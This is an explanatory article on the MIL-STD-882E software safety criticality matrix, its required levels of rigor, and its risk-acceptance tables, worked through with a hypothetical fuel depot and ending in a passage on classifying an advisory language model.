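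A separate rule can still make the design unacceptable. For example, *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) includes an optional launch safety task. It was written for the Space and Missile Systems Center, which bought space systems for the Air Force. Under that task, a design for safety-critical command and control is acceptable if it would take at least three independent failures to cause a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. If the hypothetical depot followed this rule and counted the software as one component, neither the valve with no backup nor the valve with only a float switch would meet it. The design with the switch, the meter and the hose safeguards would meet it as long as the devices fail independently.

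### Changing the matrix for one program

According to Appendix B of the standard, a program's own matrix, if approved, should meet or exceed the tasks in Table V. A buyer could therefore raise the entry for category 3 and Catastrophic from index 2 to index 1, but lowering the entry for category 2 because of the float switch would go against the guidance. Because Appendix B is optional, the binding requirement is the approval, which prevents a weaker matrix only if the approving officials apply the guidance.

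The 2010 handbook mentions that a program might have only three levels of rigor. If such a program merged indexes 3 and 4, it would have to do the index 3 work for both to stay within the guidance. Merging them at index 4 would drop the analysis of requirements and architecture that index 3 functions need.

A program can also change the results without changing the matrix. The Space and Missile Systems Center listed no change to section 4.4, but it widened the definitions of mishap and severity to include the loss of a space system's ability to perform its mission. If a software fault left a satellite intact but permanently unable to send data, a contractor might argue under the standard's own definitions that no mishap had occurred, because nobody was hurt and nothing was broken. The Center's definitions rule out that argument, so more software is assigned a severity and an index that requires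 work.

### How designers use the matrix

According to the *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*, the index is most valuable while engineers are still deciding which functions to give to software. A low index means the software will be expensive to verify, and at that stage they can still change the design.

One option is to reduce the software's autonomy. At the constructed depot, going from the float switch alone to the full set of safeguards changes the index from 1 to 2. This removes the requirement to analyze the code, but the depot has to buy and maintain a handle, a meter and two hose devices. The first safeguard prevents most of the overflows but does not reduce the required analysis. A team that looked only at the index would have no reason to install it, so the team also needs the separate risk assessment.

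The valve software with its handle and the display with its backups are both in category 3 and both have index 2, so the index doesn't help in choosing between them. MIL-STD-882E also gives an order of preference for dealing with hazards, which does help. Eliminating the hazard comes first, followed by changing the design, adding engineered devices, adding warnings, and relying on signs, procedures and training. This order favors the valve software because its safeguards are mostly devices, while the display depends partly on an operator noticing a gauge or an alarm.

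Designers can also move a function out of software altogether. The handbook notes that developers often choose software to save weight, power, heat or maintenance even when something simpler would do the same job. At a fuel depot, where weight hardly matters, a mechanical meter could close the valve after a preset volume, and software would only record the delivery for the invoice. Engineers would then have to assess the meter as hardware, but according to the handbook, that should cost less than verifying software.

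Partitioning means keeping safety-significant code apart from the rest, in separate modules or on separate processors. Suppose the example depot runs one program of 20,000 lines, of which 1,500 control the valve. If the invoice code can overwrite the level reading or keep the processor busy while the tank fills, a fault in it can cause an overflow, so it doesn't belong in category 5. It does belong there if it runs on its own processor and can't affect the valve. The valve function has index 1 in both designs, but partitioning limits the index 1 work to 1,500 lines.

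The handbook also recommends fewer safety-critical functions and keeping each one simple. The function that closes the valve doesn't need to correct the volume for temperature or calculate the price. Moving those calculations elsewhere leaves less code to analyze and fewer ways for the function to fail. Software can also reduce other hazards, for instance by stopping a fill when a sensor detects vapor, but that function is itself safety-significant and needs its own index.

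### Can a team argue its way to less work?

The people who classify the software usually work for the program that has to pay for the verification. A contractor that moves a Catastrophic function from category 2 to category 3 avoids the code analysis, and one that moves it to category 5 avoids all of the safety work. Because the category definitions are unclear, a contractor can try to justify these changes.

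The matrix removes some of the temptation to argue a function down a category, because moving a Catastrophic function from category 1 to category 2 gains the contractor nothing. To gain anything, the contractor has to claim category 3, which requires redundant safeguards for every hazardous condition, and a reviewer can check that claim against the design. For numerical fault trees, the Joint Services guide recommends Smith's starting assumption that the software always fails. Suppose a contractor at the example depot claims category 3 because the design has both a float switch and a meter, but both stop the flow by closing the same valve. Once the software has failed, a single jammed valve is enough to overflow the tank, so the safeguards aren't redundant.

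Lowering the severity may be easier than justifying a move to control category 3. If an analyst decides that a spill could not credibly cause a fatal fire, and that the worst outcome is an injury with a few lost workdays, the closing function goes from Catastrophic to Marginal. In categories 1 and 2, its index then changes from 1 to 3, which saves more work than a successful claim to category 3. The worksheet makes this harder to do unnoticed, because the analyst would have to rule out the fire in every row where fuel spills.

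The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities also require a justification and the buyer's approval for any change to the category definitions. Changes to the table of required tasks need approval from both the buyer and the program's safety working group. The Authorities warn that cuts made for budget or schedule reasons will probably leave more safety risk, or at least make it harder to get the system through review.

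These approvals work well against a contractor who wants to change the rules, but less well against one who interprets the existing rules generously, one function at a time. To catch generous interpretations, the guidance relies on documentation. The guide requires a thorough record of each classification, and the results go into a hazard tracking system that the buyer has approved. The Space and Missile Systems Center adds a list of the safety-critical and safety-related functions, with the hardware, software or people responsible for each. A reviewer can use these records to find a doubtful claim only if they know the design well enough to recognize one.

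The 2010 handbook gives a good reason for a buyer not to insist on index 1 for everything, even though that would avoid the argument. Time, money and skilled people are limited, and the matrix is meant to direct them to the software with the most control over the worst hazards. If analysts at the constructed depot have to examine every line of the invoice program, they have less time for the valve software.

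Some programs avoid the work without disputing the category. Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, reports that programs often stop their safety analysis once they have assigned the index, then label the relevant requirements as safety requirements and test them. In his judgment, this gives review boards evidence of index 3 work at best, even for functions with index 1 or 2. Whitford, a practitioner, gives no figures, so his slides don't show how common this is. Where programs do this, getting the category right does little to change how much work the software receives.

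## What each level of rigor requires

Table V of MIL-STD-882E sets a minimum amount of work for each criticality index.

| Index | What the program must analyze | What it must test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety-specific testing |
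| 4 | Nothing | Safety-specific testing |
| 5 | Nothing, once safety engineers have assessed the function as "Not Safety" | Nothing |

Requirements, architecture, design and code describe the same software in increasing detail. In the hypothetical fuel depot, one requirement is that the software close the valve if no fresh level reading arrives within two seconds. The architecture divides the program into modules, such as one that receives readings and one that commands the valve. The design specifies how the valve module calculates the age of a reading, and the code is the program text.

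Suppose the design restarts the two-second timer whenever a message arrives, even one that repeats an old reading. If the sensor freezes and keeps sending the same value, the valve stays open. The requirement and the architecture are sound, so a team working at index 3 could do all the analysis in Table V and miss the mistake, unless a test happened to expose it.

Table V doesn't define "in-depth" or explain how to do the analyses. A note below the table refers readers to the joint handbook and to AOP-52, a NATO guide to munitions software.

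### From the minimum to a task list

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities turn this minimum into a list of 61 tasks in Appendix A of their guide, covering the work from the first requirements to the end of testing. Software with index 4 needs 26 of these tasks, index 3 software 37, index 2 software 48 and index 1 software 53. The remaining eight apply at every index or when the buyer asks for them.

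| Index | Examples of tasks that first apply at this index |
|---|---|
| 4 | Link safety requirements to hazards, test each unit of code, review every safety test case |
| 3 | Review requirements for completeness, link code to requirements, rerun all tests on changed safety functions |
| 2 | Separate high-index code from the rest, test with abnormal inputs, check simulations against real hardware |
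| 1 | Walk through and inspect the code, check every path through a safety function, achieve the strictest test coverage |

At index 4, the guide requires analysts to identify the safety requirements and link them to hazards, while Table V of the standard requires only testing. Moving from index 2 to index 1 adds just five tasks, but four of them involve going through the logic and code in detail, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of the added work.

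The 2010 joint *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* has a shorter example for a program with three levels of rigor. Each level includes all the tasks of the levels below it, and a note after each task names the group responsible. For instance, programmers run the unit tests, and safety engineers calculate the remaining risk.

### Tracing requirements and separating code

Traceability is a documented chain from each hazard to the requirement that controls it, the code that implements the requirement, and the test that checks the code. At the example depot, the chain could start with the fire, continue through the two-second rule and the valve module, and end with a test that unplugs the sensor. If a link is missing, a reviewer can see that nobody has dealt with a cause of the fire, or that nobody has tested the fix.

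Engineers also trace code back to requirements. LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, points out that this reveals code that no requirement calls for. At the depot, it would reveal the installers' test mode, which opens the valve for 30 seconds. The guide requires links from requirements to hazards at indexes 1 to 4 and from code to requirements at indexes 1 to 3. At indexes 1 and 2, it also requires two-way links between requirements and tests, though even a complete set of links doesn't show that the tests are good.

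Partitioning is a required task at indexes 1 and 2, and it also affects the amount of testing. If the depot's invoice code shares a program with the valve code and nothing separates them, the guide requires the team to retest the invoice code as rigorously as the valve code after a change.

### Reading the code

At every index, developers check their code against a coding standard, such as the rules of the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association. Only index 1 requires a code-level safety analysis. Analysts first identify the safety functions and the modules that perform them. They then decide what to look for, such as errors in equations or fault handling, and review the code with specialists' help.

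The guide's questions for this review include whether the code contains anything dead or unused, since a later change could reactivate it. Several others concern tasks that run at the same time. In a data race, two tasks use the same data at the same moment and one of them gets a corrupted value. For example, the depot's program might store the level as thousands of liters plus a remainder. If the valve module reads the level during an update from 5,995 to 6,005, after the remainder has changed but before the thousands have, it gets 5,005, which is 1,000 liters too low.

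In a deadlock, two tasks each wait for something the other holds, and neither can continue. If one of them is the valve module, it never sends the command to close the valve. Both problems depend on exact timing, so ordinary tests can miss them. Analysts must document any error they find and report it to the developers, even if it is in safety-significant code they had not planned to examine.

### Making the software fail on purpose

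In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure and watch how the software responds. At the constructed depot, they might cut the sensor cable, corrupt a message, or stop one of two processors halfway through a fill. In the handbook's example, only the top level includes fault injection. The guide calls for failure-mode tests at every index from 4 to 1, but requires tests with abnormal inputs, such as out-of-range values or counters that reach zero, only at indexes 1 and 2.

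*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report, describes two incidents that show the kinds of faults such tests are meant to find. In February 2005, a computer that managed the fuel on an Airbus A340 malfunctioned during a flight from Hong Kong to London. A backup computer was working correctly, but faulty logic left the malfunctioning one in charge. One engine lost power and a second began to fluctuate. The pilot diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely. A test that made the first computer fail in the same way could have exposed the faulty logic.

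In the other incident, in September 2004, a countdown timer reached zero and shut down the voice link between controllers and aircraft over southern California. The backup system failed within a minute of starting. The Federal Aviation Administration already knew about the timer fault and had ordered staff to restart the main system every 30 days until it could install a correction, but the staff had not followed the order.

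Who runs the tests matters too, because a programmer who misreads "two seconds" as "twenty seconds" will probably repeat the mistake in the test. In the handbook's example, somebody independent watches the unit tests at the middle level. At the top level, somebody independent of the developer runs the safety-critical integration tests, which check several modules together. The guide is weaker on this point. It calls for independent reviews of requirements, design and code only when the buyer asks for them, whatever the index, so even index 1 code may not get one.

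Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that the software still works. The National Research Council cites a Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of the recalls, and in 192 of those, developers had introduced the defect during maintenance. These figures are a strong reason to retest after every change, but they cover only recalls, so they don't show how often changes introduce defects.

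The guide requires full regression testing of changed safety functions at indexes 1 to 3. The handbook's example table lists this requirement under the top level, LOR-1, but the entry reads "100% regression testing on all LOR-3 software", and LOR-3 is the table's lowest level. This is probably a numbering error, but a program that copied the table into a contract could end up fully retesting only its least critical software.

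### A coverage example on the fuel valve

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. A decision is a point where the software does one thing if an expression is true and another if it is false. The expression can combine several conditions, each true or false. The guide and the handbook's example use four measures of coverage.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Where it applies |
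|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement in the code | Guide, indexes 1 to 3 |
| Branch or decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | Handbook's example, top level |
| Condition/decision coverage | Also make every condition both true and false | Guide, indexes 1 and 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | Guide, index 1, and handbook's example, top level |

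Suppose the example depot adds a backup level sensor. The software must close the valve if the latest reading is "full", or if both the main and backup sensors have stopped reporting. The expression has three conditions, so there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Latest reading is "full" | Main sensor silent | Backup sensor silent | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
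| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Close |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Stay open |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Stay open |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Close |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the main sensor, and the result changes, so the main sensor affects the decision by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the backup sensor, and tests 2 and 4 for the "full" reading. The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can be enough.

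Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the requirement has "or", so the valve closes only if the reading is "full" *and* both sensors are silent. With working sensors, the valve would never close at "full". Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, achieve condition/decision coverage. The valve would correctly close in the first and stay open in the second, so a team that ran only those two would miss the mistake. Tests 1 and 4 would catch it, because in both the valve would stay open when it should close.

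MC/DC measures only how the tests exercise the existing code. If the programmer forgot about silent sensors, the tests could achieve full coverage without ever trying one. The four tests could also miss a wrong time limit. If the code waited 20 seconds instead of two before treating a sensor as silent, and the testers waited a minute before looking at the valve, all four tests would pass. In use, the valve could then close too late, because a real tank overflows 18 seconds after the fuel passes the "full" mark.

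Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, sees little evidence of how effective MC/DC is. The example shows that MC/DC can catch a mistake that weaker coverage misses, but not how often programmers make such mistakes or how many of them other tests would find.

### Who agrees on the task list

The buyer first supplies a task list, usually the one in the guide. The developer adapts it to the program and includes it in the system safety plan, which the buyer must approve. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities also want the programmers and testers to agree to the list, since they will do much of the work. They may propose dropping a task that seems to give little benefit for its cost, if they justify the cut and consider the added safety risk. The Authorities strongly recommend getting the outside safety review boards to agree as well, because a board could otherwise reject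 the shortened list once the work is finished.

The guide advises programs to change the indexes at which a task applies and to leave the task's wording unchanged where possible. In its example of an exception, a program with a very large number of safety requirements and a tight schedule limits one requirements review to the safety-critical requirements and records the reason.

The handbook guards against careless lists differently, by keeping its general table of possible tasks vague so that programs are less likely to paste it into their own documents without thinking.

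### Purchased and reused software

A purchased component gets its index the same way new code does, because the index depends on what the component controls. In the handbook's example, the team labels purchased and existing components while deciding what to make and what to buy. If a system already in use has never had the safety analysis, the guide requires the team to do it at the next change.

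The analysis can be difficult because suppliers often keep their source code private. If the constructed depot bought its valve controller from a catalog, the team could cut the sensor cable and test the response, but it couldn't inspect the code or measure MC/DC. It could pay the supplier for access to the code or for existing test evidence, or it could add independent safeguards until the controller no longer needs index 1. If it did neither, it would have to report the code analysis as incomplete.

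Evidence from another certification scheme can help if it covers the right things. Black Duck's *coverity risk mitigation for do178c*, a vendor document, notes that military programs often apply the civil aviation standard to airborne software derived from commercial products. But under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, vendors can often leave problematic features out of the version they submit for evaluation, according to the National Research Council. A buyer who switches those features on is using software that nobody has evaluated.

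### Levels in other safety standards

Other fields also grade software by how much depends on it, but they use different inputs.

| Standard | Field | Levels, most demanding first | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | US military systems | Index 1 to 5 | Severity and the software's degree of control |
| DO-178C | Civil aircraft | Level A to E | Severity of the effect on the aircraft |
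| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | Safety integrity level 4 to 1 | How much a safety function has to reduce the risk |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Automotive safety integrity level D to A | Severity, exposure to the situation, and whether people can avoid the harm |

DO-178C requires the work most similar to the guide's. Its coverage rules follow the same steps, with statement coverage at level C, decision coverage at level B and MC/DC at level A. The standards differ mainly in how strictly they prescribe the work. LDRA notes that DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 set specific objectives for each level, while the military handbook offers example tasks for the buyer and developer to discuss.

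IEC 61508 sets a numerical limit on how often each safety function may fail, which MIL-STD-882E does not do for software. But for the software itself, IEC 61508 recommends techniques according to the safety integrity level, so in practice it also relies on how people develop and check the code.

The automotive standard's criterion of whether people can avoid the harm resembles the control category, but LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, find no direct alignment between the two standards' levels. They still recommend using the automotive safety measures and analyses for military electrical and electronic systems, because MIL-STD-882E offers little detail on which measures suit which level of risk. A supplier with a level D braking controller could therefore reuse its analyses and test results on a military truck, but the program would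 still have to determine the controller's index.

### Does more rigor make software safer?

AdaCore, which sells programming tools, says in *What is DO-178B?* that this earlier edition of DO-178C aims for confidence in proportion to how critical the software is. Confidence is different from safety, and few studies measure whether software developed at a higher level of rigor has fewer dangerous faults. The military handbook states that each task, done successfully, makes the software less likely to contribute to a mishap, but it calls this reduction in likelihood "a qualitative engineering judgment".

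The National Research Council found evidence that certification schemes work "hard to come by". Its two main examples were aviation and computer security. Many people credit certification and the culture around it for aviation's excellent safety record, and software had played a part in only a handful of aviation incidents. The Council called certification in computer security a "dismal failure". Vendors typically hired a contractor to write the documents that the Common Criteria required, and a product could pass even if the evaluators did not deeply understand how it worked.

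The contrast suggests that documents alone achieve little. It doesn't prove that the aviation process works, because aviation also has experienced suppliers, backup systems and thorough accident investigations. Security products also face attackers who search for faults, which makes their record look worse.

A better test would compare the faults in code from different levels. The software of the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, seemed to allow such a comparison. In about 1996, two firms examined it with static analysis, which checks code without running it. *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) covers the use of this technique on aircraft software. In a separate magazine article, German drew conclusions about DO-178B from the C-130J results, and compared level A with level B code to judge the value of MC/DC.

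Daniels (2019), who led one of the analysis teams, disputes those conclusions in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a pair of messages to a system safety mailing list. He says the teams worked during development, before most of the code had been through DO-178B verification. A comparison of level A and level B would therefore be weak evidence about MC/DC. The teams also counted every anomaly in about seven classes, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents.

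The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. The best, the mission computer software, had four, according to Daniels. Its developers used SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada that makes code easier to verify with tools. Daniels accepts that Ada programs did better on average than C programs, and that automatically generated code did better than handwritten code. Only one program used SPARK, so the skill of its developers could explain much of its result.

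Daniels wrote from memory more than 20 years later, and he works in software safety, so he isn't neutral. But his objection about timing is specific, and it is enough to rule out the C-130J figures as evidence against DO-178B. Martyn Thomas, who edited the National Research Council's report with Daniel Jackson and Lynette Millett, replied that if the data was that poor, the article had misled him. The figures don't show that DO-178B works either, since nobody counted the faults that remained after verification.

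In a 2006 paper quoted by the safety consultancy Adelard, McDermid and Kelly reported a consensus in parts of the field that about one fault per 1,000 lines of finished code is world class. They considered fewer than 0.1 faults per 1,000 lines exceptional. At one fault per 1,000 lines, the 1,500 lines that control the constructed depot's valve would contain one or two faults. Whether either could cause a fire depends on where it is in the code, which a fault count doesn't show.

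The worst C-130J program does support the case for a rigorous process. Daniels was told that its supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write the program. The design didn't match the requirements, and the code didn't match the design. The certification reviewer rejected the program, and another supplier replaced it. A process that makes developers show how requirements, design and code fit together can catch a supplier like that before anyone flies the aircraft. It also gives the buyer evidence to use in deciding, before the software has any service record.

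Developers of dependable systems do far more reviews, documentation and testing than commercial developers, but the National Research Council judged their methods to be much the same, and inadequate for complex systems. In one case it describes, a US soldier in Afghanistan used a handheld satellite receiver to set the coordinates for an air strike. He saw a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The device was designed to reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change. The strike reportedly killed three soldiers. Full MC/DC would not have helped, because the code did what its designers intended.

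The Council proposed first stating explicit claims about what the software must guarantee, then gathering evidence for each claim and having experts judge whether it is enough. For the receiver, one claim would be that it never sends a target closer to the user than a set safe distance. Many of the military tasks could supply evidence for this claim, particularly hazard analysis, traceability and fault injection. But a team can complete all of these tasks without stating the claim, and then nobody checks whether the evidence supports it.

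## What happens when required work is not done or defects remain

A program can skip work that the criticality index requires, or it can do the work, find a defect and leave it in place. MIL-STD-882E has a table for assigning a risk level in each case. Table VI, which is mandatory, covers missing work. Table B-I, an optional example in Appendix B, covers known defects.

### Missing work and who accepts the risk

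If the required tasks for a function are "unspecified or incomplete", the program must document the software's contribution to the system's risk at a level fixed by the index. The program manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk, and must document the choice.

| Index | Level when tasks are missing | Who may accept the risk | Must the user representative agree? |
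|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Component or defense acquisition executive | Yes |
| 2 | Serious | An official at program executive officer level | Yes |
| 3 | Medium | Program manager | No |
| 4 | Low | Program manager | No |

The two right-hand columns come from the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020). A component acquisition executive is the top buying official of a military department or agency, and a program executive officer oversees a group of programs. The user representative speaks for the people who will operate the system. In a trial before the system enters service, the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk fills this role. The representative must be equivalent in rank to the official who accepts the risk, which makes it harder for that official to overrule them.

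Suppose the hypothetical fuel depot has valve software and an independent float switch, so the function has index 1. The team analyzes the requirements, architecture and design and completes all the tests, but runs out of money before the code analysis. Table VI therefore rates the software's contribution to system risk as High. The program manager can find the money or, with the user representative's agreement, ask the acquisition executive to accept the risk. If the depot had the full set of safeguards, the index would be 2 and Table V wouldn't require a code analysis, so no one would have to accept a risk for omitting it.

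The word "unspecified" covers work that the contract didn't require, so a buyer can't avoid the High entry by leaving the code analysis out of the contract. The entry also applies when the team can't do a task, whether because a supplier withholds its source code or because the task has no counterpart for a trained AI model.

An official has to accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to the hazard, and the Joint Services guide applies this to tests as well as operation. A trial fill with real fuel at the example depot would therefore need its own acceptance, while a trial with water would not expose anyone to a fuel fire. If the risk later turns out to be higher than the official believed, the program has to seek acceptance again.

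These authorities appear to be current. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and lists no change to DoDI 5000.88 since it came out. However, the Air Force redesignated its program executive officers as portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*. The instruction refers to the *level* of program executive officer, so the authority to accept Serious risks presumably passes to portfolio acquisition executives.

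### How well Table VI fits the missing work

The risk level in Table VI doesn't depend on how much work is missing. A team that skipped only the code analysis and a team that did nothing both get High for an index 1 function. Once a program has decided to seek acceptance of a High risk, it has no reason under the table to finish the other tasks. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities partly make up for this by requiring the program to document each unmet test criterion and account for it in the risk assessment. The executive can then see what is missing, even though the level is the same.

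Table VI rates unexamined index 1 software High without anyone having estimated a probability. By contrast, a hardware hazard with a Catastrophic outcome is High only if its probability is at least Occasional, meaning that the accident is likely to happen sometime in the life of the item. For software, the burden is therefore on the program to show that the risk is lower.

At its lower end, the table is more lenient than the hardware matrix. Software in control category 3 with a Marginal mishap has index 4, so its risk contribution is Low if nobody tests it. In the hardware matrix, a Marginal risk is at least Medium unless the hazard has been eliminated. The difference doesn't change who accepts the risk, because the program manager accepts both Low and Medium risks.

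The program manager's authority to accept Medium risk creates a conflict of interest. A manager who is short of money can skip the index 3 analysis and then accept the resulting risk without the user representative's agreement. For indexes 1 and 2, someone outside the program decides whether to accept the risk. That person may also want the system delivered on time, but the user representative has a direct reason to object.

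A central record can discourage officials from accepting risks carelessly. *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), which supplements Air Force safety rules for the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, requires a database of accepted High and Serious risks. Safety offices above the center can look up each risk's current status. The requirement doesn't cover the Medium and Low risks that program managers accept themselves.

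### Grading a known defect

Table B-I grades a defect by what would still prevent a mishap after the defect takes effect. For Catastrophic and Critical mishaps, the main criterion is how many independent, working safeguards remain.

| Risk level | Safeguards left against a Catastrophic or Critical mishap |
|---|---|
| High | No interlock, or the defect leads directly to the mishap |
| Serious | One interlock or human action |
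| Medium | Two interlocks or human actions |
| Low | Three interlocks or human actions |

Suppose testers at the example depot find that a brief power dip makes the software open the valve without a request. In the worst case, the hose is lying on the ground and the spilled fuel catches fire. The result depends on the safeguards against this particular failure.

| Constructed design | What can still stop the spill | Risk level |
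|---|---|---|
| Float switch in the truck's tank | Nothing, because no fuel reaches the tank | High |
| Hose contact that cuts power to the valve | The contact | Serious |
| Hose contact and a seal in the hose end | The contact and the seal | Medium |
| Contact, seal and a spring-loaded handle with its own shutoff | All three | Low |

If the handle only cut power to the same valve as the contact, a strict reviewer would count the two as one safeguard, and the last design would be Medium. Similarly, when a program has rejected or only partly implemented a safety requirement, the Joint Services guide tells analysts to consider how many other safeguards exist, how they combine logically, and whether the system can detect the failure and recover.

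How often the power dips doesn't affect the level. Table B-I assumes the defect occurs during normal use or a credible abnormal condition, so a defect that appears once in ten years gets the same level as one that appears daily.

The High and Serious rows both apply when the only safeguard is a person. If an attendant with a hand valve were the depot's only protection against the spill, the High row would apply because no interlock remains, and the Serious row would apply because one human action remains. High is the more cautious choice. In Smith's nominal figures, an operator fails ten times as often as a piece of hardware, but the two count equally in the lower rows.

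Under the criteria for lesser mishaps, a defect that leads directly to a Marginal or Negligible mishap is a Serious risk, so a fault that always spilled a cupful of fuel could need acceptance at program executive officer level. This is stricter than the hardware matrix, which never rates a Negligible mishap above Medium. Because Appendix B is guidance, a program can correct this in its own criteria.

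Under Table B-I, even code that works safely can carry a risk. Suppose the depot's written requirement allowed the software to wait 20 seconds for a fresh level reading, but the programmer used two seconds. The tank overflows after 18 seconds, so the requirement is unsafe even though the code is safe. The risk level in the table is Low. The likely danger is that somebody later changes the code to match the requirement.

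Skipping required work can be rated a higher risk than a known defect. In the design with all the safeguards, skipping the design analysis is a Serious risk, while the stray opening command is Low or Medium. This makes sense because the safeguards against a known defect can be counted, whereas skipping the analysis may leave an undiscovered defect that bypasses them.

### Software in a fault tree

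Neither table gives the probability of a mishap, which engineers often estimate by combining the possible failures in a fault tree. An AND gate means that every failure below it must happen to cause the event above, so engineers multiply the probabilities if the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough, the tree uses an OR gate, and they can add the probabilities when they are small. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* describes the main result of the analysis as a set of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that can cause the unwanted event.

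In the example depot, the unwanted event is an overflowing tank. One minimal cut set is a valve that jams open, and the other is a software failure together with a float switch failure. By Smith's nominal hardware figure, the valve and the switch each fail once in 10,000 times. It is harder to choose a failure probability for the software.

Smith quotes a rule from the 2010 joint handbook that analysts must set the probability of software errors to one "where no supporting analysis or assurance rationale is provided". At the depot, this makes the probability of an overflow about two in 10,000. With perfect software, it would be one in 10,000, because the valve could still jam. The true figure lies between the two if the hardware figures are right and the tree is complete. Analysts can tell that a better valve would help about as much as perfect software, even if they don't know how reliable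 the software is.

Smith doesn't state a period of exposure for his figures. If two in 10,000 is the probability per fill, a depot with 20 fills a day would have more than one overflow a year. The same number would be reassuring if it covered the valve's whole life.

Setting the software's failure probability to one also covers mistakes in the requirements, which a failure rate based on tests against those requirements would miss. NASA notes in its guidance on software fault trees that even normally functioning software can lead to a hazard.

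### Does Smith's method get around the refusal to quantify?

Smith's check of the control category is consistent with the standard, which doesn't quantify how often software fails. He says explicitly that he doesn't try to estimate this either. His result is the probability of an accident *if* the software fails, which depends on the hardware and the operators.

He addresses the problem more directly when he varies the software's failure probability in his fictitious launching system. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 cut the probability of an inadvertent launch from about one in a million to about four in a trillion. Lowering it to one in a billion cut the launch probability to about one in 10<sup>32</sup>.

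The first drop is by a factor of about 270,000, although the software became only ten times as reliable. In a tree of independent failures, a drop that large is possible only if some cut sets contain at least six software failures, each contributing a factor of ten. But software failures often have a common cause, such as a misread requirement or shared code. If one mistake caused all six, the probability of that combination would fall only by a factor of ten. Setting the probability of software failure to one avoids this error because the result no longer depends on assuming that the software failures are independent.

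Completing every index 1 task doesn't justify entering one in 1,000, because Table V lists tasks and gives no failure rates. A team might still argue that it does, since the handbook's rule applies only where there is no supporting analysis or rationale. In the tree with the float switch, the number would hardly matter. With no backup, it would change the contribution of software failures from certain overflow to a one in 1,000 chance, and that entire reduction would depend on a number nobody had measured.

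Smith advises a program that wants a less demanding category to consider changing the design, though he notes that operational needs sometimes leave no alternative to autonomous software. At the hypothetical depot, a second shutoff that didn't depend on the valve would reduce the risk of an overflow regardless of the software's failure rate.

### Why completed tasks don't prove low risk

Missing index 1 work means High risk under Table VI, but completing that work does not by itself mean Low risk. A project team could complete every task and still find that the valve opens by itself after a power dip. With only the float switch in place, that defect would be High under Table B-I.

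Under section 4.4.3 of the Department of Defense standard, which is mandatory, the results of the level-of-rigor tasks must go into the risk management process. The tasks provide a level of confidence in the software and reveal causes and hazards that may need attention. Appendix B adds that, after the work is finished, safety engineers and developers should assess their confidence in each safety-significant requirement and function. Insufficient evidence "should be assessed as risk", so signing off every task is not enough if the tests were poor.

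This answer addresses the logic of the objection but leaves a practical gap. Table VI covers missing work and Table B-I covers known problems, but neither has an entry for software with every task done and no known defects. Appendix B lets officials accept the risk if there is evidence that the program has identified the hazards and their causes, put the safeguards in place and verified them. It leaves the risk level to "quantitative and qualitative judgment and evidence", so two careful teams could give the same finished valve software different levels.

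## Where a model that only advises a human falls

Suppose the hypothetical depot installs a language model that reads sensor data and delivery records and displays text on a screen, but can't open or close anything. None of the five control categories in MIL-STD-882E is called "advisory", although the supplier might use that word and expect less rigorous treatment. The model could fall into category 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on what the operator has to do with its advice and what else would prevent a mishap.

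The control category does not depend on whether the software is a trained model. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) worked through a fictional Navy program for delivery robots and found that severity, control category and criticality index are the same whether or not a function uses machine learning.

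Some safety offices sort AI by its role. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from an Army aviation safety office, places AI that helps humans make decisions near the bottom of a scale that ends with AI whose decisions nobody can override. A model at that level could still be an operator's only warning of a fire. The office has begun to adapt its criteria for software's control authority to AI, so Army practice may change.

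### Four uses of one model

In the first use, the constructed depot has a hand valve and no other alarm. The model monitors the level readings and alerts the operator to close the valve when the truck is full. As with the earlier display for this valve, the operator has 18 seconds to act and nothing else to rely on, so the alarm is category 2.

In the second case, a vapor alarm has stopped a fill, and the operator asks the model whether it is safe to restart. The depot also has a fixed detector that keeps the pump off while vapor remains, a second detector of a different make with its own alarm, and a handheld meter that the operator reads at the hose. Any one of them would prevent an unsafe restart. The model is one of several independent sources for a critical decision, so its advice is category 3.

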